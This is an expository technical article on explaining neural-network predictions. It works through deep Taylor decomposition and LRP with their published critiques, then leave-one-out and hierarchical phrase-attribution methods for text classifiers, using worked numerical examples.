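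Earlier in 2015 Sebastian Bach, a co-author of the preprint, had led the team that introduced LRP, which keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Many rules meet this condition, and Montavon and colleagues describe the original choice among them as mainly heuristic. One of their aims was to justify such rules by deriving them from the Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a function near a point from its value and derivatives there.

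### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

Let f(x) be a function that is never negative and measures how much of some object an image x contains, with f(x) = 0 meaning none. A heatmap gives each pixel p a relevance Rₚ(x). Montavon and colleagues define three properties:

- A heatmapping method is conservative if the relevances of the pixels always add up to f(x).
- It is positive if no pixel ever gets a negative relevance.
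- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

Conservation corresponds to DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta, except that the pixel relevances sum to the output itself. Positivity is a stronger requirement because it assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object. If both properties hold, an image without the object must get a heatmap of zeros, because there are no negative values to cancel positive ones.

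Very different heatmaps can all be consistent, though. A method that gives every pixel the same share of f(x) is consistent, and so is one that gives all of f(x) to the first pixel. Montavon and colleagues use both examples to argue that no one can list every property a good heatmap should have. The algorithm has to supply the properties left unstated.

### Expanding the whole network at once

The Taylor expansion of f around a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, is

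f(x) = f(x̃) + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε

The first term is zero, so the output equals the sum plus ε, which contains the terms with second and higher derivatives. The relevance of pixel p is its term in the sum. Most of the terms in ε involve several pixels, and the method leaves them out because there is no obvious way to divide them among those pixels.

In the preprint's example, x is a photograph of a building and the root point x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference x − x̃ therefore contains only the building, and multiplying it by the derivatives shows which of the building's pixels mattered. A good root point removes the object and changes as little else as possible, so Montavon and colleagues suggest using the root nearest to x. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − x̃, so all the products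 are positive or zero. The heatmap is then positive, but it is conservative only if ε is zero.

Even a simple function can have more than one nearest root. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally close. The expansions around these two roots are both exact, but the one around (0, 1) gives all the relevance to x₁, and the one around (1, 0) gives it all to x₂.

In large networks, finding the nearest root takes an iterative search, which is slow when the network needs a lot of computation to run and may fail because the problem is not convex. Even when the search succeeds, the root often looks identical to the original image, since a tiny, well-chosen change to the pixels can be enough to remove the classifier's detection. The difference x − x̃ is then invisible noise and can't explain the detection.

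### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by splitting the problem up. The output neuron gets a relevance equal to its activation. The method then treats the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron j as a function of the activations xᵢ in the layer below, finds a root of that small function and expands around it. Neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ at x̃⁽ʲ⁾) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

where x̃⁽ʲ⁾ is the root for neuron j. Two neurons in the same layer usually have different roots, so there is no single image that serves as the comparison. If every local expansion is conservative and positive, the final heatmap is too.

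Montavon and colleagues work this out for a network with one hidden layer:

xⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ) and output = Σⱼ xⱼ

The derivation requires every bias bⱼ to be zero or negative. The output is the sum of the hidden activations, which cannot be negative, so it is zero only if all of them are zero. Expanding the output around this point, the only possible root, gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation, Rⱼ = xⱼ.

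The step from a hidden neuron to the inputs leaves a choice. Take one active neuron with weights wᵢ and relevance R = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. Its roots form a whole line, or a plane in higher dimensions. To pick one, start at x and move in some direction v until R reaches zero:

1. The root has the form x̃ = x − tv for some number t.
2. At the root, R − t Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ = 0, so t = R / Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.
3. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so input i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = wᵢvᵢt.

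Substituting t gives the general rule:

Rᵢ = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R

The shares add up to R for any direction v, so the decomposition conserves relevance. An inactive neuron has R = 0 and passes no relevance to its inputs. With several hidden neurons, each input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all of them.

### The w², z⁺ and bounded-pixel rules

Montavon and colleagues choose the direction according to the values that the inputs can take.

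If any real number is allowed, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights, v = w. This is the w² rule:

Rᵢ = (wᵢ² / Σₖ wₖ²) · R

All shares are positive or zero and don't depend on the input, which affects only R, the amount the neuron distributes. Heatmaps therefore differ between images only because the hidden neurons' activations differ.

Activations that come out of a ReLU cannot be negative, and the nearest root may break that limit. The z⁺ rule stays within it by holding every input with a negative weight fixed and shrinking the others towards zero. So vᵢ = xᵢ where wᵢ is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere, which gives

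Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖ⁺) · R

where wᵢ⁺ is wᵢ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the inputs with positive weights have reached zero, only negative terms remain in the sum, so R must have reached zero somewhere along the way. This argument needs the bias to be zero or negative. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short workshop version, accordingly offers the rule for any ReLU neuron with positive inputs and a negative bias.

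Pixels have both a lowest value lᵢ ≤ 0 and a highest value hᵢ ≥ 0. For them, the method moves from x towards the least favourable image the limits allow, with lᵢ wherever the weight is positive and hᵢ wherever it is negative:

Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖ − lₖwₖ⁺ − hₖwₖ⁻) · R

where wᵢ⁻ is the negative part of the weight. Montavon and colleagues call this the zᴮ rule, with B for the box of allowed values. Every numerator is again positive or zero.

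The z⁺ rule was already in use. The original LRP work included a rule with two parameters, α and β, that handles positive and negative terms separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + bⱼ⁺) − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻ + bⱼ⁻)) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and α − β must equal 1. With α = 1, β = 0, positive inputs and no positive bias, the rule becomes the z⁺ rule. Users had previously tuned α and β until the heatmaps looked good, and the Taylor argument gave a reason for one setting. The preprint's supplement reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one image network but gave heatmaps that were too sparse on another.

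### One neuron, five answers

The neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 at the input (3, 1). The squared weights are 4 and 1, so the w² rule assigns 3.2 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂. The z⁺ rule assigns all 4 to x₁, the only input with a positive weight. The table also includes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, leave-one-out with zero as the replacement value, and gradient×input.

| Method | Point of comparison | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
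|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² rule | root (1.4, 1.8) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| z⁺ rule | root (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | (0, 0) | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Setting one input to zero | (0, 1), then (3, 0) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient×input | (0, 0), by extrapolation | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The methods disagree even about the sign of x₂'s score. The weight on x₂ is negative, and setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 4 to 5, which suggests a score of −1. The w² rule gives +0.8 because it compares the input with a point where x₂ = 1.8. The actual value of 1 is lower, and lowering x₂ raises the output. Using the rule means assuming that the nearest point where the neuron is zero is the right comparison, whether or not such an input would ever occur.

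The z⁺ rule assigns relevance only to inputs with positive weights. It holds x₂ at 1 and lowers x₁ until the neuron's output is 0, so x₂ gets zero relevance. A reader might wrongly conclude from this that changing x₂ would have no effect.

DeepLIFT assumes that (0, 0) is a meaningful neutral input and that both inputs should share one average slope. Between the reference and the input, the sum inside the ReLU rises by 5 and the output rises by 4, so each input's score is four fifths of its weighted value. The z rule, another member of the deep Taylor family, gives the same scores. It sets v = x, moving from the input straight towards (0, 0) and stopping at the first root, (0.6, 0.2). The scores match because the output stays at zero for the last fifth of the way to (0, 0).

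Leave-one-out scores each input separately, and here the scores add up to 3. Gradient×input extends the slope at (3, 1) in a straight line to (0, 0). The line reaches −1 there instead of 0, so the gradient×input scores add up to 5.

The choice of rule also matters within the deep Taylor family. If both inputs lie between 0 and 3, the bounded-pixel rule gives scores of 3 and 1. If they lie between 0 and 5, it gives 2.4 and 1.6 for the same neuron and input. Every split of the neuron's output of 4 has a corresponding root: for any number a, the root (3 − a/2, 5 − a) gives x₁ a score of a and x₂ a score of 4 − a. When a is between 0 and 4, the scores and the root's coordinates are all non-negative, so neither consistency nor the requirement that inputs be non-negative narrows the choice.

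### Relevance models for deeper networks

In the network with one hidden layer, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is a known function of the inputs. This no longer holds deeper in a large network. The relevance of a neuron that responds to fur, for example, depends both on how strongly fur is present and on whether the layers above use fur as evidence for the class in question. Montavon and colleagues therefore need a relevance model, a function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below it and is simple enough to expand.

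One option is to train such a model. The min-max relevance model has the same form as the small network:

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ vᵢⱼxᵢ + aⱼ) and predicted relevance = Σⱼ yⱼ

The model's bias aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ vₗⱼRₗ + dⱼ) depends on the relevances Rₗ in the layer above. It is never positive, and it suppresses features that the upper layers do not use. Training fits the parameters v and d by minimising the squared difference between predicted and true relevance. The same propagation rules then apply to the model, and the heatmap is conservative up to the prediction error. The drawback is the extra training for every neuron that needs a model.

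The training-free model relies on an approximation. Suppose that the layer above has used the z⁺ rule, and that neuron k pools a group of detection neurons xⱼ, for example by taking their sum or maximum. Its relevance is then

Rₖ = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ

where cₖ is the ratio of the pooled value to the plain sum, and dₖ collects the influence of the layers above:

dₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₘ xₘwₘₗ⁺

Montavon and colleagues treat cₖ and dₖ as constants. They point out that cₖ stays the same if all the activations in the group grow by the same factor or swap places, and that the group affects dₖ mainly through one term in a sum over many neurons, though this second argument is weaker for narrow layers. If both are constant, the relevance is the activation times a fixed number, so it has the same roots as the activation, the fixed number cancels, and the rules for one layer carry over unchanged. The user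 can then run one backward pass, applying the w² or bounded-pixel rule at the input and z⁺ in every other layer. Much of the later criticism concerns the approximation that cₖ and dₖ are constant.

### The experiments on digits and photographs

The first test in the preprint used pairs of handwritten MNIST digits, placed side by side in a 28 × 56 pixel image. One half could contain a digit from 0 to 3, which the network had to detect, and the other contained a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had 400 hidden neurons and one output, with a target of 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 if there wasn't. These targets gave all positive examples roughly the same total relevance, which made the heatmaps easy to compare.

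All methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel by its squared derivative, also marked the empty border of the image. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network gave selective but incomplete heatmaps and lost much of the relevance to the terms in ε. The w² rule gave blurred heatmaps that were not well aligned with the digits, as one might expect, since it ignores pixel values when dividing up relevance. The bounded-pixel rule also gave blurred heatmaps, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

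Montavon and colleagues repeated the test with a second hidden layer of 400 neurons. The single Taylor expansion now wrongly assigned relevance to the distractor, and deep Taylor decomposition was less affected. The trained and training-free relevance models gave heatmaps of similar quality. Montavon and colleagues take this as evidence that treating cₖ and dₖ as constants does little harm, but it comes from one small network whose biases they had forced to be zero or negative during training. They also plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the output and found that the two matched for the training-free heatmaps, which makes those heatmaps fully conservative. This confirms the algebra, but the rules would be just as conservative if they explained the network badly.

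The training-free version also produced heatmaps for two larger networks, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, both trained on ImageNet to classify photographs. The heatmaps picked out the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat and both frogs in one picture. Sensitivity analysis gave one frog more weight than the other and missed part of the shark's outline. The deep Taylor heatmap was more diffuse for overlapping sheep in front of a background of the same colour. Heatmaps were sharper for GoogleNet, the more accurate classifier, than for CaffeNet.

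The rule about biases does not hold in real networks. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that absorbs some of the relevance, so the pixels no longer account for all of it, and they skipped normalisation layers when passing relevance backwards. They judged the heatmaps for photographs by eye and left numerical comparisons to other work. The heatmaps tend to cover the object that a person would point to, which makes them plausible but does not show that they reflect how the network reached its decision.

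### Roots must lie in the input's linear region

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) re-examined the derivation because other researchers had cited the theory as grounds for trusting LRP.

They first argue that a Taylor expansion is valid only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. A ReLU network divides its input space into such regions. Within a region, the same neurons are active, the gradient is constant, and a first-order expansion is exact. Across a boundary, the gradient can change completely, and there is no limit on the error.

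The neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) has an active region and a flat one. The roots (1.4, 1.8) and (1, 1) lie exactly on the boundary, where the method uses the slope of the active side, and the expansion works. The point (0, 0) also gives an output of zero, but it lies in the flat region, where the derivatives are zero. An expansion around it therefore gives both inputs a score of 0 and leaves the whole output of 4 unexplained. Sixt and Landgraf use this kind of case against the claim that non-positive biases make the origin a valid root. The objection is correct, but it has little effect on the rules for one layer, which need a distant zero only to guarantee that R reaches zero somewhere between the input and that point.

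The problem is more serious in deeper networks. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where roots can lie. At each layer, a valid root must still lie in the linear region of the network above it. The number of these regions can grow exponentially with depth, so they can be tiny. Montavon and colleagues had moved to local expansions partly because the nearest root of the whole network was too close to the input to be useful, but the proof implies that valid roots are still confined in the same way.

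Nothing in the training-free version keeps the roots inside the right region. Sixt and Landgraf tested how often they leave it by building a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases, and calculating the roots explicitly for 1,000 random inputs. They tested four rules: w², z⁺, LRP-0 (basic LRP without the stabilising ε) and the γ rule, a later LRP rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. A valid root must have the same gradient as the input, so the gradients should match in 100% of cases. They matched in 38.70% of cases under the γ rule with γ = 1, and the other rules also fell short of 100%. For 13.85% of roots under the γ rule, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, so moving to the root removed nothing.

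Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the true figure could be lower still. But the network was tiny and untrained. The result refutes a general guarantee, which is all Sixt and Landgraf set out to do, but it doesn't show how often roots fall outside the input's region in a trained image classifier. They expect larger networks to do worse because those networks have more regions.

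### Fixed roots give the gradient, moving roots give anything

If all the roots lie in the right region, the method's result depends on whether they move when the activations change slightly.

Take a hidden neuron with activation a, root ã and slope g towards the output. Its relevance is g(a − ã). To pass this relevance down another layer, the method has to differentiate it with respect to a. If ã stays fixed, the derivative is just g, the ordinary derivative of the network. The same happens at every layer, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that the end result is

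R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the chosen logit and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. With x̃ = 0 and no relevance at zero, this is gradient×input. A fixed root for each linear region is a perfectly legitimate choice, and an economical one, since the search has to run only once per region. Yet it brings back the plain gradient, which the layer-by-layer approach was meant to improve on.

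If the root changes with the activation, the derivative becomes g(1 − dã/da). A root that moves half as fast as the activation halves what the layers below receive. One that stays a constant distance from the activation reduces it to zero, and one that moves in the opposite direction increases it. Someone who can choose how each root moves can therefore set these factors to produce any heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is under-constrained, because it can justify every explanation and so supports none in particular.

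Their general definition does not require the relevance to be zero at the root, so some of this freedom goes beyond what Montavon and colleagues recommended. But the freedom remains even with that requirement, since every split of the single neuron's output of 4 in the example above had a root where the neuron's output is zero. The w² and z⁺ rules each give a specific answer, but justifying that answer means justifying the choice of direction, which the theory guides only loosely. Shapley values, by contrast, are the only scores that satisfy a certain set of four axioms.

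Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the boundaries between regions, but each expansion would then add another order of derivative. A network with n layers would need derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave. The second-order terms also do not vanish in LSTMs or transformers, and later variants such as AttnLRP use their own rules for these networks. Sixt (2024) again concluded in a doctoral thesis that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient×input.

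### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

The study of the theory grew out of an observation by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019). In *When Explanations Lie*, they tested a range of methods that propagate modified gradients or relevances, including deep Taylor decomposition, LRP, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers, so replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers gave the same heatmap. Gu, Yang and Tresp likewise found that LRP explanations did not distinguish between classes.

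For the z⁺ rule, this happens because every share is positive or zero. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. Starting on the right gives the mirror image, so after three layers the two heatmaps are almost identical. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron instead passes down 150% and −50%, the total is still conserved, but the split after two layers is 2.5 and −1.5, so it is still clear which side the relevance started on.

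In a real network the shares vary with the input and the weights, but multiplying many non-negative matrices has the same effect. The product approaches a rank-1 matrix, so only the overall scale of the heatmap still depends on where the relevance started. Rescaling the heatmap for display usually removes this remaining dependence.

Users of LRP can reduce the problem by mixing rules. According to Sixt and Landgraf, applying z⁺ in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones produces heatmaps that change with the class. But they add that the pattern within the convolutional layers stays fixed, and the upper layers can only strengthen or weaken parts of it on a coarse grid, such as one of 8 × 8 cells.

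Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) defended the z⁺ rule with a test in which the right answer was known. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as what shape a certain object has, and checked whether the relevance fell on the object the question was about. The z⁺ rule did particularly well. They suggested that the independence from later layers might dominate only in very deep networks.

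Sixt and Landgraf reproduced the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues reported. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question about the same scene. The highlighted region moved when they changed the question but did not visibly change when they changed the answer.

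Both teams could be right because of the network's architecture. The network divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all pairs of cells and attaches a representation of the question to each pair before the later layers process them. Because training adjusts the image and question parts together, cells that match the question produce stronger activations, and the z⁺ rule assigns more relevance to strong activations. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without reflecting what the later layers do with it.

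Some overlap between the heatmaps for the two answers is reasonable, since the evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" are in the same place. But a heatmap that is the same for either answer can't explain why the network chose "cube". Sixt and Landgraf point out that it would also stay the same if someone retrained the final layers to give different answers. They recommend methods with a simpler rationale, such as deleting information from the input and checking whether the output changes.

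## Leave-one-out: removing a word or phrase and running the classifier again

Leave-one-out needs no propagation rules. The score given earlier for a single word extends directly to a phrase p:

LOO(p) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without p)

As before, f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to label y for text x. After removing a word or phrase, one can close the gap or fill it with something neutral, and the choice affects the score.

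The user also has to decide which pieces of text to remove. Most current models read subword pieces, while people think in words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which tokenizers often split into several pieces. It removes whole words, partly because the models it compares split text differently. Other cues are longer than a word. *CafGa* (2025) gives the example "made it worth it" and describes an interactive explanation tool that lets users mark the spans they want scored. Scoring every possible phrase would give a reader too much to look at, since even a 20-word sentence contains 210 spans of consecutive words.

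### Erasing vector dimensions, words and sets of words

Li and colleagues measure the effect of erasing a feature with the loss S = −log P(correct label), which is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as it becomes less sure. The importance of a feature is the relative change in the loss, averaged over examples:

importance = average of (S without the feature − S) / S

The paper prints the difference the other way round, but its tables give helpful features positive scores, as this version does.

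Dividing by S makes the scores depend heavily on how confident the model was before the erasure. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.105 and the score is 9.5. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a score of only 1.1. Scores can't go below −1, because the loss can't fall below zero.

In their first experiments, Li and colleagues set single dimensions of 50-dimensional word vectors to zero in small networks trained for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. With GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 dominated instead. Networks retrained without either dimension performed as well as before. A high score therefore shows that one trained model depends on a feature, but not that the task requires it.

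Li and colleagues compared three networks that sort film-review sentences into five sentiment classes: a simple recurrent network (45.3% accuracy), an LSTM (50.1%) and a bidirectional LSTM (52.6%). All three gave high scores to words such as "masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic". "Masterpiece" averaged 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the one-way LSTM and 3.3 in the simple network. They conclude that the LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words. Part of the gap may come from the division by S, because the same drop in probability produces a larger score when the model is more confident.

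Because the measure uses the correct label rather than the predicted one, a negative score marks a word that pushed the model away from the correct label. The sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" has a negative label, and "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it removed 90% of the loss. Other such words described the plot instead of the film's quality, or appeared in ironic remarks and unfulfilled wishes ("i should be enjoying this").

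Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Trying every set is impossible for a review of 120 words, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second network to decide whether to delete each word. The reward was 1/n if deleting n words changed the label and zero otherwise. A penalty for switching between keeping and deleting within a sentence favored removing whole phrases.

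They tested the search on hotel reviews, with classifiers that rated one aspect at a time, such as service or location. The search found opinions about the relevant aspect, but with a bidirectional LSTM it had to delete more words than with a memory network (a model that uses attention over words and sentences), and it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. The search is approximate, so a smaller set of words may exist.

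### Which output to compare

Removing a phrase can change the probabilities of the other labels without changing the probability of the predicted label. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and removing a phrase changes them to (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). The phrase scores 0 for the predicted label, although the third label is now more probable than the second.

A distance between the two distributions registers the change. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the original probability:

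0.7 ln(0.7/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.19 nats

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.16, so a KL score needs a stated direction. Neither measure can be negative, so they show that the phrase mattered but not which label it supported.

For a single label, one can measure the change in the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p. Suppose that removing a word always lowers the log-odds by 3. If they fall from 1 to −2, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.12. If they fall from 8 to 5, it drops only from 0.9997 to 0.9933, about a hundredth as much. The log-probability also changes little when p is near 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the equivalent result for gradients: as p approaches 1, the gradient of the log-probability vanishes, while that of the log-odds does not.

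*Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits inside language models, reports probability differences alongside logit differences because probability differences always lie between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. Distances between whole sets of logits can also mislead because they count every pair of possible outputs equally, whereas the KL divergence gives more weight to probable ones (*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, 2026). A removal that only reshuffles the logits of very unlikely outputs therefore produces a large logit distance and almost no KL divergence.

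For one text and one label, leave-one-out ranks words in the same order whether it uses the probability, the log-probability or the log-odds, because all three rise and fall together. The raw logit can give a different order because it ignores the other classes. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, can rank tokens differently even for the probability and the log-probability. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied it to a language model's answers to 120 questions and found an average correlation of only 0.47 between the two rankings of prompt tokens.

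Some commercial models restrict the choice by rounding their outputs. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied classifiers that choose among options described in the request. One of them, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals. For 58% to 67% of the words or short spans they removed, the probability was 1.00 both before and after the removal, so the effect on the log-odds could be anything from negligible to very large.

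### Redundant words and negation

Suppose a review contains two words of praise. The "positive" logit is 2 if at least one of them remains and −1 if both are removed, while the "negative" logit is always 0. A second example uses the text "the film is not interesting", with invented but realistic probabilities for the label "negative".

| | Two praise words, label "positive" | "not" and "interesting", label "negative" |
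|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Without the first word | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Without the second word | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Without both | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Score of the first word | 0 | 0.80 |
| Score of the second word | 0 | 0.30 |
| Score of the pair | 0.61 | 0.40 |

In the first text, each word scores 0 because the other is enough to keep the probability at 0.88, as in the saturated network that motivated DeepLIFT. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.27 and reverses the decision. A score of 0 therefore means that removing that word alone doesn't change the probability, but the word can still affect the classification.

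Brom and Weigang applied leave-one-out to Laya, an open-weight classifier that they had fine-tuned on requests to a voice assistant. One Portuguese request asked for the time difference between California and New York. The model chose the right category with a probability of 0.997, and the word "horária" (the "time" in "time difference") alone accounted for 0.995 of it. Another request asked for notifications about calendar events. The probability was 0.9999, and no single removal changed the decision. The model was almost certain both times, so its confidence did not show that only the first decision depended on a single word.

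Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the next token once the rest of the prompt is known. Two exact copies of an instruction therefore both get zero. The researchers consider this a strength rather than a fault, because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important. But in their example, where two people give the same directions to a café, they want the first person to get the credit. Their measure would give both people zero, leaving the decision to turn left unexplained.

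Negation causes a different problem. In the second text, "interesting" gets a positive score for the label "negative". Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) use the same phrase to illustrate this in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. The score correctly describes the effect of removing the word, since "the film is not" is less clearly negative than the full sentence. The model also handles "interesting" well, since the probability of "negative" falls to 0.10 without "not". But someone who sees "interesting" highlighted as evidence for "negative" might conclude that the model has misunderstood the word.

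The score of a pair generally differs from the sum of its words' scores, and the gap has a simple formula. For two words a and b, define their interaction as

I(a, b) = f(x) − f(x without a) − f(x without b) + f(x without both)

Then

LOO(a and b together) = LOO(a) + LOO(b) − I(a, b)

For the two praise words, the interaction is −0.61, because when one is removed the other still supports the label. The pair therefore scores 0.61 more than the sum of the word scores. For "not interesting", the interaction is +0.70, because "interesting" supports "negative" only in combination with "not". Its word scores add up to 1.10, although a probability can fall by at most 1. The word scores add up to the phrase's score only if the interaction is zero.

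### How hierarchical methods choose and score phrases

Since word scores don't determine phrase scores, some methods use interactions to decide which phrases to score. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts one span in two. At each step it tries every possible cut and chooses the one with the weakest interaction between the two parts. It computes the interaction as above, but averages over cases where neighbouring spans are present or absent. This produces a tree from the full text down to single words.

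HEDGE then does the opposite of leave-one-out. It keeps only the span, replaces everything else with padding, and subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the predicted class. If one of the two praise words alone gives a probability of 0.88 for "positive", it scores 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 instead of 0. In one example from the paper, a positive review contains the phrase "not a bad". BERT, a pretrained transformer, treated the phrase as a unit and classified the review correctly. An LSTM did not capture the link between "not" and "bad", and "bad" pushed its prediction towards "negative".

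Chen and colleagues tested word rankings by deleting the top 20% of words and measuring the average drop in the predicted label's probability. For BERT on short film-review sentences, the drop was 0.479 with HEDGE and 0.464 with leave-one-out. The gap was wider on longer reviews, at 0.411 with HEDGE and 0.335 with leave-one-out, which would make sense if longer texts repeat their evidence more often. Leave-one-out sometimes did better when they deleted fewer words, and they suspect this is because the test resembles leave-one-out.

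In a stricter comparison, Brom and Weigang divided each request into at most eight words or spans and ran the model on every combination of them, so they could calculate Shapley values exactly. Deleting spans in the order given by Shapley values or HEDGE reduced the log-odds fastest, and leave-one-out order reduced them most slowly. HEDGE detected redundant evidence with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), and an index based on exact Shapley interactions reached 0.90.

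HEDGE only considers continuous phrases, but words that work together may be far apart. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The key evidence is "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. The paper's method starts from single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. It measures interaction by how much one group's score changes when the other group is absent. With leave-one-out scores, this is the absolute value of the interaction formula above, so redundant words count as strongly linked. HEDGE's printed formula minimizes the signed value instead, so it would tend to separate redundant words first.

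Using these groups improved on plain leave-one-out by more than seven percentage points on average in deletion and padding tests. When Ju and colleagues allowed only neighbouring groups to merge, the results were worse on both datasets, so at least some of the gain came from linking distant words.

Jin and colleagues point out that a phrase's leave-one-out score also depends on the words around it. To estimate what a phrase contributes in general, they replace up to ten neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model, measure the effect of masking the phrase in each version, and average over 20 versions. For BERT, these averaged scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was, compared with 0.41 for ordinary leave-one-out. But agreement with human ratings is a measure of plausibility. It doesn't make the averaged score a better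 account of a particular prediction, because averaging gives the usual effect of a word like "very" on the classifier rather than its effect in that sentence, which leave-one-out measures.

### When confidence is a poor measure

Leave-one-out also depends on the classifier's probability to be informative. Neural networks are often overconfident, even on meaningless text, so the probability may barely change when important words are removed, or may change for trivial reasons. Wallace and colleagues therefore kept the removal step but replaced the probability with a measure of how well the training data supports the prediction.

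After training, the method stores the hidden representation of every training example at each layer. For a new text, it finds the 75 most similar stored representations at each layer. The conformity score is the percentage of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class, and a word's importance is the drop in conformity when the word is removed. Classifying by neighbours instead of the softmax barely changed accuracy. On film-review sentences, an LSTM scored 86.6% with neighbours and 86.7% with the softmax.

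The new scores picked out fewer words. In sentences averaging 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.65, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for the gradient. Conformity also ranked "terribly" as less negative in phrases like "terribly impressive". Wallace and colleagues made 66 positive examples containing such phrases and ranked the words from most to least negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 with ordinary leave-one-out and 7.9 with conformity.

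They regard the conformity scores as more precise because the scores agree better with how people read the sentences. That agreement is again evidence of plausibility. If removing "terribly" raises the softmax probability of "positive", ordinary leave-one-out correctly reveals a flaw in the softmax classifier. Conformity scores measure the effect on a different output, the neighbours' vote, which can stay the same when the probability shifts.

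A test on natural language inference is more informative, because earlier researchers identified words that give away the answer in that dataset. For example, "sleeping" and "cat" often appear in the second sentence of a pair when it contradicts the first. Conformity gave "cat" an average importance rank of 1.42, compared with 3.62 for ordinary leave-one-out, and ranked most of the other giveaway words higher too. This suggests that conformity is better at exposing such shortcuts, provided the model uses them.

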